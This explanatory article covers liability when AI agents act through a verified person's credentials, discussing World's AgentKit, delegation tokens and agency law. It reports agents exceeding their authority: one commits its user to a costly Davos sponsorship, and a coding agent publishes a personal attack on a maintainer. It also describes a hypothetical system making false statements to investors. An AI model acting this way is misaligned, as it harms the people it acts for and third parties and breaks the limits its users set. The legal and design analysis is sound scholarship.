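# Who is accountable when a verified human lends their identity to an AI agent

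## What an identity check proves and what it leaves open

An identity check lets a website, bank or employer confirm that an account belongs to a real person. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying, posting or signing in, with little or no step-by-step instruction from a human. When an agent acts through an account that a human has verified, the check still passes, and the relying party (the one that accepts the check) continues to treat all activity in the account as that human's doing. Sometimes this is correct, but sometimes the human has only lent out the credential, meaning the password, key, card or signed proof that leads others to treat its holder as a particular person.

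Businesses commonly lend human identities to agents in this way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, reports that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents their own identities. The rest use shared keys or credentials meant for humans.

Up to three parties can stand behind such an agent. The lender is the verified human whose credential it uses. The operator sets it running and gives it its task, and may or may not be the lender. The provider is the company that makes or supplies the agent or the model it runs on. (Lawyers also use the word "agent" for a person who agrees to act for another and can bind that other. An AI agent is something else.)

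In a hypothetical case, Dana has passed an identity check at an online marketplace. An AI agent uses her credential to offer a camera that does not exist, and a buyer pays $4,000 for it into Dana's account.

### Five questions in one login

Someone who calls Dana "verified" may have any of five questions in mind:

1. Does a real person exist behind the account? (identity proofing, proof of personhood)
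2. Is the holder of the credential present now? (authentication)
3. What may the holder do? (authorisation)
4. Who performed this act? (authorship)
5. Who answers for it in law? (attribution)

The marketplace confirms that Dana is a real person before she first logs in. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines identity proofing as collecting, validating and verifying information about someone to gain confidence in the identity they claim. Dana uploads her driving licence, and the marketplace checks that the licence is genuine and that she is the person on it, then keeps her name on record.

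A proof of personhood reveals less about its holder. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential that an issuer gives at most once to each eligible person. A website that receives it learns only that a person holds a valid credential, and by default neither the website nor the issuer can trace that person from one service to the next. World's AgentKit, which lets an agent carry a person's proof of being human, takes a similar approach. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this privacy has a drawback. A victim can sue the person behind an agent only if someone can identify that person, and the credential alone does not make this possible. A service can still suspend the holder, who cannot simply come back with a new credential, but suspension does not return the victim's money.

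Suppose Dana logs in with a passkey, a type of credential described in *Web Authentication*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). When she registered, her phone created a pair of keys, kept the private one and sent the public one to the marketplace. At each login, the marketplace sends a new challenge. The phone asks for a fingerprint or PIN and signs the challenge with the private key, and the marketplace checks the signature against the public key. A match shows that someone able to unlock Dana's phone is there, but not that this person is Dana. W3C warns that the procedure gives a website no "concrete identification of the user", and that the "same user" at two logins may be two different people if they share the device.

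A successful login opens a session. Dana's browser holds a session secret and sends it with later requests so that the marketplace can connect them to the login. If an agent controls the browser, the browser sends the same secret. Authentication therefore gives the marketplace evidence about the moment of login, but very little about who or what is controlling the browser when the camera listing goes up twenty minutes later.

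Authorisation involves two separate permissions, the marketplace's for the account and Dana's for the agent. The marketplace lets the account do things such as post listings and take payment, which covers the camera listing, but it has no record of what Dana allowed the agent to do. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on agents that act under standing instructions, argues that holding a user's credential is therefore not enough to show that the user authorised a particular action. A relying party would also need to know which agent acted, what authority the user had given it, and which part of that authority covered the act.

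Engineers have designed ways to supply this. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user openly issues the agent its own credential. Outsiders can then verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions it needs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Provable Authority* (2026) describes it, ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a single transaction and returns a receipt. With tools like these, the marketplace could have learned that an agent posted the listing, and perhaps whether Dana had allowed it to sell cameras, but not whether the camera existed. The tools also depend on open delegation, which a person who secretly rents out a credential has good reason to avoid.

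An identity check does not establish who authored an account's later actions. The nearest technical idea is what NIST calls non-repudiation, protection against a person falsely denying that they performed a transaction. Digital signatures support it by showing that a certain key signed a certain message, but they don't show who held the key or whether a human or a program chose to sign. Behaviour offers some clues. Adler and colleagues suggest that a dating site might suspect an agent behind an account that is active at all hours. They also expect "authentication farms" wherever a service lets people use one credential without limit. People would pass the personhood check and then hand the account to an AI, much as bot operators now pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

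Attribution is a legal decision about an act, and no log can contain it. The law may attribute an act to someone who neither chose it nor carried it out. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example in which an AI system writes to a company's investors and no human reads the letters. The paper has to assume, in brackets, that the company "made" the statements before it can discuss whether the company is guilty of anything. Most of the dispute in Dana's case is about whether such an assumption is justified.

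### What it means to answer for an act

The relevant forms of accountability are contract, tort, criminal liability and regulatory duty. The discussion below uses English law, which is broadly similar to the law in other common-law countries.

Contract law holds people to what they agreed to. A seller who promises a camera and doesn't deliver it generally owes the buyer money, however careful the seller was. In Dana's sale, the hard question is who made the promise.

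Tort, the law of civil wrongs, imposes duties on people even if they never agreed to them. The most common tort is negligence. It usually requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm, according to *New statement on liability for AI harms* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Another tort, deceit, covers lies that induce someone to act to their loss. In both contract and tort, the victim sues, usually for money, and has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

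In a criminal case, by contrast, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the usual result is a fine or prison. Regulatory duties apply to a trade or profession, such as a bank's duty to check its customers, and a regulator can enforce them with fines or by taking away a licence. One act can lead to more than one kind of liability. The Law Commission gives the example of a lawyer who files court papers citing judgments that an AI tool made up. That lawyer has almost certainly broken professional rules, may be liable for negligence, and may be in contempt of court.

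Much then depends on the person's state of mind. Someone has knowledge if they are aware of the fact that makes the act wrong, as when a seller knows there is no camera. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. Negligence requires no awareness, since the court compares what the person did with what a reasonable person would have done. Strict liability requires no fault, only that the event happened and that the defendant has the required connection to it. Vicarious liability also applies to people who did nothing wrong, such as an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness. But it requires a wrong by someone else, which makes it awkward to apply when software carried out the act.

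A legal presumption lets a court treat one fact as true once another is proved, usually until the other side disproves it. Suppose the law presumed that account holders make the listings in their accounts. The buyer would then only have to show that the camera listing came from Dana's account, and Dana would have to show that she did not make it. The buyer cannot inspect Dana's phone, and Dana may have no evidence that she did not make the listing, so whoever has the burden of proof may well lose.

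Offences that require knowledge or recklessness are hard to apply when an AI agent acts. In the Law Commission's investor example, a company's AI system has learned that false statements win more investments, and it makes them. English law punishes anyone who does this knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of any false statement, and it was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. That is difficult to show if the risk had looked remote. If a prosecutor can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, there is no criminal liability, even though investors lost money because of the false statements.

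Negligence covers more cases, but only where someone failed to take reasonable care. The Law Commission also imagines a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Its makers would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable, because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable and the exact mechanism does not matter. But if they took all reasonable precautions, they breached no duty and the claim fails. A claim against Dana over her own agent would probably also depend on her precautions, since it is foreseeable that a sales agent might produce a false listing. The buyer would face an extra obstacle, because English courts are slower to find a duty of care where the loss is purely financial.

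### Why nobody can sue the agent

A court can hold only a legal person to account, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as having rights and duties. According to the Law Commission, legal personality usually includes the ability to own property, make contracts, owe obligations, and sue and be sued. AI agents currently have none of these abilities. The buyer cannot sue Dana's agent, the agent owns nothing from which to pay $4,000, and a prosecutor cannot charge it. Legislators could change this. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of legal personality.

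There would also be some difficulty in saying which agent was the defendant. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an operator can run many copies of the same model at once, and that by default an agent may remember nothing between sessions. (*Thin* and *thick* identity, the terms of *How to Count AIs* (2026), separate tracing an act to a human from picking out the agent itself.)

So liability has to fall on a human or a company. Where it falls on neither, the result is what the Law Commission calls a liability gap, and opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more optimistic. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, was published in final form on 7 July 2026. The statement also starts from the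 premise that AI cannot itself be liable, but its central conclusion, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, is that English law can generally deal with harms from AI without a new regime.

Although English law has no framework written for agents, a buyer can still sue a human under the ordinary rules. However, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce limited its statement to private law and unintended harm, so it does not cover prosecutions or operators who use agents to defraud people.

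### Dana's sale in three versions

The marketplace's records could look much the same in every version of the sale, with a verified seller, a valid login, a listing and a payment. The versions differ in who started the agent and what each person knew.

In version A the agent is Dana's own, so she is both lender and operator. She told it to sell some things from her flat, and it exceeded her instructions by listing a camera she has never owned. When the buyer paid, no human knew the listing was false. Dana later notices $4,000 she cannot explain. If she works out where it came from and still keeps it, she does so knowingly. She could have prevented the sale by requiring her approval for each listing. The provider could perhaps have prevented it by building in that step or by testing the agent more thoroughly.

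The buyer can find Dana through the marketplace, which has her name, or through the bank that holds her account. A claim against the provider is less promising, and few people would pay to pursue one to recover $4,000. The Law Commission notes that several companies may have contributed to one AI system, that it is unclear which of them owe a duty to whom, and that proving why the system acted as it did will probably require expensive expert evidence.

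In version B, Dana rented her credential to a stranger, who runs the agent and knows there is no camera. Dana doesn't know that, but she knows that someone she cannot vouch for is trading under her name and paying her for it. What she suspected about the reason will matter to any charge that depends on recklessness. The stranger could have prevented the harm by not committing the fraud, and Dana by refusing the deal or cancelling the credential before the sale. A provider might have blocked the task if it could have seen it, but no provider is monitoring the agent if the stranger runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer. The buyer can find Dana, but finding the stranger may depend on what she can tell them, and she may have only a username and a few incoming payments.

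In version C, someone used the credential without Dana's knowledge, perhaps a thief who copied the session secret from her laptop or a relative who knows her PIN. That person knows there is no camera, but Dana only finds out about the sale when the payment appears or the buyer complains. How much she could have done to prevent it depends on how the credential got out. She can keep her PIN to herself, but she can't fix a flaw in the marketplace's software. The marketplace might have noticed an unfamiliar device. Dana is again the person the buyer can find, and she has to explain a sale she had no part in when the marketplace has a record of a normal login.

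## World's AgentKit: an agent that carries a person's proof of being human

AgentKit is a set of software tools for registering AI agents under a person's proof of personhood. Websites can then check that an agent is registered to a real, unique human without learning who that human is. The company Tools for Humanity develops AgentKit for World (formerly Worldcoin), an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

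AgentKit depends on World ID, World's proof of personhood. To get a World ID, a person looks into an Orb, a device roughly the size of a football that photographs their irises. Iris patterns differ from person to person, so World can use them to stop anyone from enrolling twice. The holder keeps the World ID in a phone app. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), the system creates no central database of individuals and encrypts identities so that the company cannot read them.

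World released a test version of AgentKit in March 2026, when it had verified nearly 18 million people in more than 160 countries, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. In June it widened access to people who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Unchained reported that these users generate an API key, a secret string of characters, to link their agent to their proof of being human. In October World began offering AgentKit to banks in a package that also includes the World ID app and a tool for verifying people in Zoom calls, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). World named Bain Capital and VanEck Funds as design partners but did not name a bank that had started using the product, as Abrams (2026) pointed out in *World launches World ID suite for banks*.

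### How the check works

Browserbase, which supplies web browsers for AI agents to control, gives human-backed agents a "Verified" browser that anti-bot services recognise. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* explains how an agent qualifies.

The operator passes the Orb check, then registers the agent's wallet. A wallet here is a pair of cryptographic keys, like the pair behind a passkey, and the public key determines the wallet's address. Registration adds the address to AgentBook, a public registry on World's blockchain that links wallets to verified humans. Each wallet is registered only once, and one person can register many agents.

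Each time the agent wants a browser, it signs a short message with the private key and sends it to Browserbase's gateway, the server that opens sessions. The gateway then takes four steps:

1. It decodes the message.
2. It checks that the message has the right fields and has not expired.
3. It recovers the signer's address from the signature. (The message and signature together are enough to calculate the public key, and the address is a shortened hash of that key.)
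4. It looks up the address in AgentBook to confirm that it belongs to a registered human.

If any step fails, the agent still gets a session, but with a standard browser and no error message.

An agent that passes has shown that it can sign with a certain wallet and that a verified person registered that wallet at some point. The short expiry time prevents a thief from copying a signed message and reusing it a week later, but a thief who has the private key can sign a new one.

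The message an agent signs contains very little about the task. Exa, a search service that also accepts AgentKit, gives a sample in its *World AgentKit*. The sample contains Exa's web address, the time, a one-off number and a sentence about verifying that a real human backs the agent. It includes no instruction from that human, so an agent would sign the same message whether it was looking up camera prices or looking for people to defraud.

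World's nonprofit foundation distinguishes these questions. In August 2026 it wrote to US regulators about identity checks for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. World Foundation's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) lists ten kinds of assurance. AgentKit's check covers two of them, that there is one distinct human and that the agent controls the credential. Separate items cover whether the human approved a particular action and what authority they gave the agent. The foundation also accepts that someone who controls a credential may not be the person who was originally verified.

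### What happens after the session opens

Browserbase checks the proof only when it creates a session. The session then stays verified until it ends, no matter what the agent does or who directs it. Software connects to the browser through a private web address, which Browserbase warns customers not to share because it grants access to the browser. Someone who obtained the address could presumably use a verified browser without having a World ID.

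The websites the agent visits can identify the browser as a Verified Browserbase browser, but they never receive the proof, the wallet address or the World ID. If Dana's agent visited the marketplace this way, the marketplace would have whatever login the agent used there and a sign that the browser came from Browserbase. Without the wallet address, it could not look up the seller in AgentBook. A defrauded buyer who obtained the marketplace's records would then have to go to Browserbase, which might be able to match the session to a wallet.

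A service that runs the AgentKit check itself learns more. When Exa looks up a wallet, it gets a "humanId", an anonymous identifier shared by all of one person's agents. Exa uses it to ration free searches. Since every service consults the same registry, two services that compared records could probably tell they had dealt with the same person, but they wouldn't know it was Dana.

### The case for leaving out the name

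AgentKit is useful for limiting how much one person can take. Exa gives each verified human 100 free requests a month for each of two services, and registering a second agent does not increase the allowance. In June World tested a similar limit by offering 500 hats to verified humans, one each, with agents doing the shopping. The agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders. All 500 hats went, to buyers in four countries, and nobody could get a second one by creating another agent. (The test was not designed to find out whether anyone had got a second hat through a friend's World ID.)

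Without such limits, a website may not know how many people it is dealing with. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Within days of its launch, 1.6 million agents had registered, and the platform could not reliably say how many people were behind them. Many other sites block agents because they can't tell which ones are legitimate. A proof that lets these sites count the people behind agents, without learning their names, gives them a reason to let some agents in.

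There are good reasons not to ask for the name. People use agents to look up illnesses and contact lawyers, and attaching a name to every request would let companies build a detailed record of someone's life. World also has a poor record with regulators. Kenya's High Court ruled that World had illegally collected Kenyans' biometric data in 2023, and Spain ordered it to delete the iris data it had collected there. A database connecting irises, names and agents' activities would be much more dangerous if stolen or misused than the system World describes.

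### Can anyone identify or disconnect the backer?

According to Unchained, World wants AgentKit to become the "accountability layer" for an economy in which agents transact for people. AgentKit lets a website cut off all of a person's agents at once, but as with other anonymous credentials, this doesn't get a victim's money back.

The Paypers reported that Tools for Humanity's chief product officer compared AgentKit to delegating power of attorney. The comparison is generous, because a power of attorney identifies the person giving authority and the person receiving it, and sets out what the recipient may do. The AgentKit proof identifies a wallet, but doesn't name the person behind it or describe the limits of the agent's authority.

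World does not appear to offer a way to identify that person. If the company really can't read the encrypted identities, a court order could not make it produce a name from them. Browserbase's and Exa's instructions do not include a procedure for requesting a name. A World ID holder also has no duty like that of a car's registered owner, who can be required to say who was driving.

Payment records may be a better lead. Browserbase's customers pay in USDC, a digital dollar, and can use the same wallet to pay and to sign AgentKit messages. Payments on a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so an investigator might trace them to an exchange that has checked its customer's identity. But Browserbase also allows customers to pay and sign with separate wallets, which makes the connection harder to find. Even a successful trace identifies whoever funded the wallet, who may not be the World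 ID holder.

Revocation seems easier, although the details are uncertain. Beeble reported that users can see in World's app which agents have access and can withdraw it at any time. Browserbase says that ending a session does not unregister the wallet, but its guide includes no step for unregistering it. Only the backer can revoke access.

World has also been making its users harder to track. A protocol upgrade in April 2026 introduced one-time nullifiers, according to ForkLog. A nullifier is a code that lets a service recognise repeated use of a World ID without knowing whose it is. If the code works only once, a person's separate actions are harder to link. That protects honest users, but it could also make it harder to show that the same person was responsible for two frauds.

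### The trade in World IDs

People were selling World IDs well before AgentKit existed. In May 2023, sellers in China advertised verified IDs for as little as $30. World said people had taken money to sign up and had let the resulting ID go to a buyer's app instead of their own. These IDs passed the uniqueness check because each one came from a different person. In September 2024, Singapore's government said police were investigating seven people suspected of offering services for buying and selling Worldcoin accounts and tokens.

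The current size of the trade is hard to know because a sold ID can look exactly like any other. Some of World's later features should make buying an ID less attractive. When a user verifies on a platform, the app can use the phone's camera to compare the user's face with the Orb's record, so a buyer may need the seller's face to pass. The April upgrade also lets users recover their accounts, which might allow a seller to take back a sold ID. Still, the World Foundation told regulators in August 2026 that people can steal, share or transfer digital credentials, and recommended extra checks for higher-risk actions.

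AgentKit makes it easier to rent out a World ID. According to Exa's instructions, registration starts with a command that contains the agent's wallet address, and the World ID holder then verifies in World's app. The holder doesn't have to prove in a separate step that the wallet is theirs. A stranger could therefore pay Dana to approve a wallet that only the stranger controls. She could do this on her own phone without handing over her World ID, and a face check would succeed because the face would be hers.

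Browserbase's guide assumes that the person operating the agent is also the person who passed the Orb check. This is probably true of most customers, but the four steps can't confirm it. A ban on lending, like Singapore's for its national digital identity, Singpass, would be hard to enforce here because the authorities would not know whom to prosecute.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

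Other designs give up some of this privacy to keep a better record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. It recommends replacing impersonation, where the agent uses the person's login and the website's log shows only that person, with delegation, where the log shows both the person and the agent.

The difference lies in the access token, a piece of data that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. After the user logs in and approves certain permissions for an agent, an authorisation server issues a token that identifies both of them. The user is identified in a field usually called "sub", and the agent in another, such as "act". The service can check the permissions and record both identities each time the agent acts. If the agent gives part of its task to another agent, the second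 agent should get narrower permissions, and the service should be able to trace them back to the original user.

If the marketplace used such tokens, its log could show that Dana's agent, not Dana herself, posted the camera listing. The marketplace could also refuse actions outside the agent's permissions.

Many agents would bypass the system, however. An agent that controls a browser can click the same buttons as its user, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions apart. If Dana cancels her agent's access, there may also be no immediate way to cancel permissions it has already passed to other agents. South suggests limiting the number of actions a credential allows, to reduce the damage if cancellation comes late.

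South also recognises a privacy risk, since a log that is good enough for an audit can also be used to follow a person from one service to another. Cryptography could help by letting an agent prove one fact, such as permission to see a medical file, without revealing its identity. But combining this with existing login standards and legal requirements is still difficult, and a victim may need the information that the cryptography hides.

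### A record that leads back to a person

Zagarella (2026) goes further in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one person's proposal from August 2026, not an adopted standard. Zagarella objects that existing records trace authority only to a key or an account, and people share and steal keys. A court may need to know years later which human gave the authority.

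In this design, an issuer first runs a biometric check to confirm that an identified person is live and present. It then signs an attestation containing a reference to that person's identity credential, the time and strength of the check, and a number tying the attestation to one grant of authority. The attestation contains no biometric data, but it does include an address where a service can find out whether the person has revoked it.

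The attestation goes at the start of the chain of permissions, and every later permission must keep a link to it. Removing or changing the attestation invalidates the signatures. Before allowing an action, a service must find the attestation, check its signature, and confirm that it is recent enough and still valid. If any check fails, the service must refuse the action, whereas Browserbase's gateway would provide an ordinary browser. The log keeps an opaque reference that investigators can later use to reach the person.

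This comes much closer than AgentKit to giving a victim someone to sue. The service doesn't need to keep Dana's name in its log, so a leak of the log alone would not expose her. But somebody must be able to connect the reference to her, or the record would not serve its purpose. The system's privacy then depends on who can make that connection and what they must show first. Requiring a court order, for instance, would protect Dana from a curious website but add expense for the buyer.

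### Permission without authorship

Even these more detailed records mainly show who gave permission and do not establish who decided to offer a nonexistent camera. A token can identify the agent that submitted the listing, but the agent might have been following a stranger's instructions, misunderstanding Dana's, or responding to a message it found online. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and a record of what it did with them.

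The record of permission can also be misleading. South warns that people whose agents send them thousands of requests will start approving them by reflex. Some systems don't require a fresh approval at all. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user can sign a general instruction, and the agent can later generate a valid approval for a specific purchase that meets the conditions, without any human looking at it. That may be fine if the user wanted to avoid being asked, but the approval is poor evidence that they chose the purchase.

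A better biometric check does not solve the problem of fronts, people who lend their names so that someone else can act unseen. It can confirm that Dana was present when she gave an agent authority, but not that the agent was working for her. If she rented out her identity, a more reliable record will point more firmly to her and away from the person who planned the fraud. Zagarella calls the human the record identifies an "accountable natural person", but only a court can decide whether that person is accountable.

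### Dana's sale with an AgentKit proof

Suppose the marketplace switches from driving licences to AgentKit proofs. It runs the AgentBook check itself and sends the buyer's $4,000 to the agent's wallet.

In version A, Dana registered her own agent, which then listed the camera without her knowledge. The marketplace can block her humanId, and with it all her agents, but the buyer has lost the easiest way of finding her. This is bad even if Dana is honest and would have returned the money. A token naming her and the agent would help the buyer identify her and help Dana show that she did not post the listing herself. Since April, World has also offered developers a way to add a human verification step to an agent's workflow, according to Business Wire, but this would have helped only if Dana had read the listing before approving it.

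In version B, Dana approved the stranger's wallet for a fee. The $4,000 goes to the stranger, and the buyer can't identify either of them from the AgentKit proof. If the marketplace blocks Dana's humanId, the stranger can pay someone else to register another wallet. A verified human root could lead the buyer to Dana, but the buyer would still need Dana or the payment trail to identify the stranger. The root also couldn't be used to distinguish this version from version A, because in both, Dana passed a live check and gave authority to an agent that posted a false listing.

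In version C, a thief copied the agent's private key. AgentBook still lists the wallet under Dana's World ID, so the proof passes. Under Zagarella's proposal, Dana could revoke the attestation once she discovered the theft, and services would then have to reject the agent. Revoking it would not undo the camera sale. The marketplace would have a signed record that Dana was present when she set up the agent, perhaps months earlier. She would need other evidence to show that someone else was using its key on the day of the sale.

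## A user's own agent: agency law and Amazon v. Perplexity

In the simplest case, Dana runs her own agent on her own account, so she is both the lender and the operator. It is still uncertain whether she is responsible for things the agent did without her asking, and whether her permission is enough to let it access someone else's website. Most of the law on both points is American.

### How one person binds another

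When people act for one another, courts apply agency law. The usual reference in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarizes the case law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published it in 2006. Courts often follow it, although it isn't legislation. Under the Restatement, an agency relationship exists when one person (the principal) shows that she wants another (the legal agent) to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person agrees.

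Suppose Dana asks her brother Tom to sell some things from her flat. Tom has *actual authority* for a sale if he reasonably believes, from what Dana has said or done, that she wants him to make it. That authority covers steps the job requires, such as answering buyers' questions, even if Dana never mentioned them, but it doesn't cover selling other people's belongings, such as a neighbour's bicycle.

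*Apparent authority* depends on what Dana has led the buyer to believe. If she tells a buyer that Tom handles her sales but privately forbids him to sell the piano, a buyer who doesn't know about the ban can still hold her to the sale. The buyer's belief must be reasonable and must come from something Dana said or did, so Tom can't give himself apparent authority by claiming to have it.

Dana can also approve a sale afterward, which lawyers call *ratification*. If Tom sells the piano without authority and Dana keeps the money once she knows the facts, a court will probably treat her as having approved the sale. She has to accept all of the sale or none of it, so she can't keep the money and refuse to deliver the piano.

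If Tom had no authority and Dana doesn't ratify, she owes nothing under the contract. The buyer can then sue Tom, because someone who makes a deal in another person's name implicitly promises that he has the authority to make it. An AI agent can't make that promise or pay for breaking it, so the buyer loses this fallback when the seller's representative is software.

Scope also matters in tort. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, but not for those committed on a "frolic", when the employee has gone off on business of his own.

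Under the Restatement's brief commentary on software, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and is an instrument of the person who uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that its designer and user never expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument. On that view, the law would treat Dana's agent more like a broken cash register than like Tom.

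### Contracts that no human has read

State legislatures took a similar position when online trade was new. The Uniform Law Commission completed a model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), in 1999, and every state except New York has enacted it. The Act covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. The official comments describe an electronic agent, despite its name, as a tool of the person who uses it.

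Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. A program and a human can also form one. Whose contract it is depends on section 9, under which an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was her act. The comments count the acts of her electronic agent as her own. The other side can prove that the record was her act in any way, including by showing that a security procedure, such as a login check, was working. A valid login is therefore evidence, but not conclusive proof, that Dana made a contract.

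Section 10 of UETA offers some relief for mistakes, but mainly to people dealing with someone else's program. A shopper who orders ten cameras instead of one may be able to cancel if the seller's software gave no chance to correct the error. A person whose own program made the mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually helps only if the other side had reason to notice the error.

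The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules. In their comments, they accepted that later programs might act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that under the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Here too, courts have to decide when an action meets that condition.

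### When the agent exceeds its instructions

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a 2026 case from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and promised that Heyneman would buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

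If a human assistant had done this, the first question would be whether the assistant had actual authority. Yao thinks Heyneman authorised the agent to arrange access but not to commit him to a large payment, while accepting that a broad instruction can be read either way. To show apparent authority, the organisers would have to point to something Heyneman himself had done, such as letting the assistant write from his email account. Even then, a careful organiser might have asked for confirmation before relying on a promise of $31,000. The 4,000 euros look more like the price of a new, smaller deal than ratification of the sponsorship.

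Heyneman is in a weaker position if the agent is only a tool. Under agency law, he could at least argue that the promise was outside the scope of the agent's authority. But if the promise came from his own tool, his private instructions to it matter little to someone who reasonably believed the message.

Apparent authority also fits poorly when the other party doesn't know that an agent is involved. A buyer who thinks Dana wrote a listing herself has no belief about anyone else's authority. German courts have adapted their rules on apparent authority to acts done under another person's name. An American court might apply estoppel, which can stop someone from disowning a transaction if she carelessly let others believe it was hers and they relied on that belief.

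The access tokens that South recommends could reduce these disputes. If a marketplace can read in the token that an agent may sell only furniture, it can't reasonably believe that the agent may also sell a camera. A buyer who sees only the listing still wouldn't know about that limit.

### Does agency law suit software?

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) defend agency law mainly as a guide for engineers. They do not think courts should apply it directly to software. Agency law has long dealt with human agents, so engineers can learn from it what tends to go wrong and design against it.

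Desai and Riedl see APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a service, as a way to stop an agent from exceeding its authority. An airline that offers an API decides which requests to accept, which limits what an agent using it can do. Training can also make models refuse harmful tasks. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train for these too. They also want agents to explain their actions, ideally in advance. In one of their examples, software that handles sales for a business owner sells a product for half its value. An explanation beforehand would give the owner a chance to stop the sale.

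*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, is more sceptical. A legal agent has to agree to act, and software can't make agreements. Programming it to behave dutifully doesn't give it a legal duty. The paper also doubts that an AI agent can be loyal to one person, because its behaviour depends on both the user's instructions and rules from the companies that train, host and adapt the model. Developers' rules override users' instructions for safety reasons. Without those rules, the agent might be perfectly loyal but would also carry out illegal orders.

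Agency law can discipline people because they have money, freedom and a reputation to lose. An AI agent has none of these, so it can't pay for harm it causes. One proposal would let AI agents hold assets through their own companies, called A-corps. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the only plausible legal agent is the company providing the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what its software does. But providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or keep customers out of court. The paper also finds no agency relationship when a coding assistant updates a blog under its user's name, which is much like what Dana's agent does.

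The two papers disagree less than one might expect, since neither would treat software as if it were Tom. They differ mainly over how much engineering can achieve. Desai and Riedl's confidence in APIs is hard to extend to browser agents, which can click anything their users can click. The objections about consent and loyalty mostly concern Dana's relationship with her provider. A buyer needs to know whether the agent's promise counts as Dana's, not whether the agent is loyal to her, and UETA can make the promise count without the software having agreed to anything.

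### Sharing out the blame in tort

Some harms involve no contract. In February 2026, a volunteer who maintains a software project reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had given the agent wide freedom to contribute code and write a blog, and reportedly did not read the post before it appeared.

For cases like this, Yao borrows from the law on people who cause harm together. Under section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person can be liable for harm done by another if they acted on a common plan, knowingly gave substantial help to the other's wrongdoing, or gave substantial help while breaching a duty of their own. The comparison is useful because courts in such cases already examine who controlled what, who relied on whom, and when someone departed from the plan. Yao doesn't claim that an AI agent is a partner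 in this legal sense.

Yao would then choose the legal rules based on how the human and the agent worked together. If the human directed every step, the software was a tool, and ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings would apply. If the human set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it, as in the Davos case, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors. If the human followed the agent's advice, they can borrow from professional malpractice law, as they might for the lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for an agent changing its own goals without checking with anyone, and compares it to an employee's frolic. That would tend to favour the user and expose the provider to a product-liability claim.

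A single incident can move from one category to another. The operator of the coding agent began by delegating a task, and a court would have to find the point at which the agent departed from it. To find that point, Yao relies mainly on the interaction log, which records instructions, tool calls and intermediate steps. The log is a sensible source of evidence, but it works best when the operator is honest and the provider keeps good records, because someone who runs an agent on a private computer to commit fraud can delete it.

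Section 876 is easier to apply when the lender and the operator are both human, because a lender who knowingly helps an operator cheat people fits the rule without any analogy between software and a person.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the system.

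Baker McKenzie points out that AB 316 preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. If an agent's mistake costs somebody money, its user can still argue that something else caused the loss, that a reasonable person would not have foreseen the mistake, or that the provider or the victim was partly to blame. The user can also show that they took proper care. The law removes an excuse without creating a new duty, so a victim still has to prove an ordinary claim.

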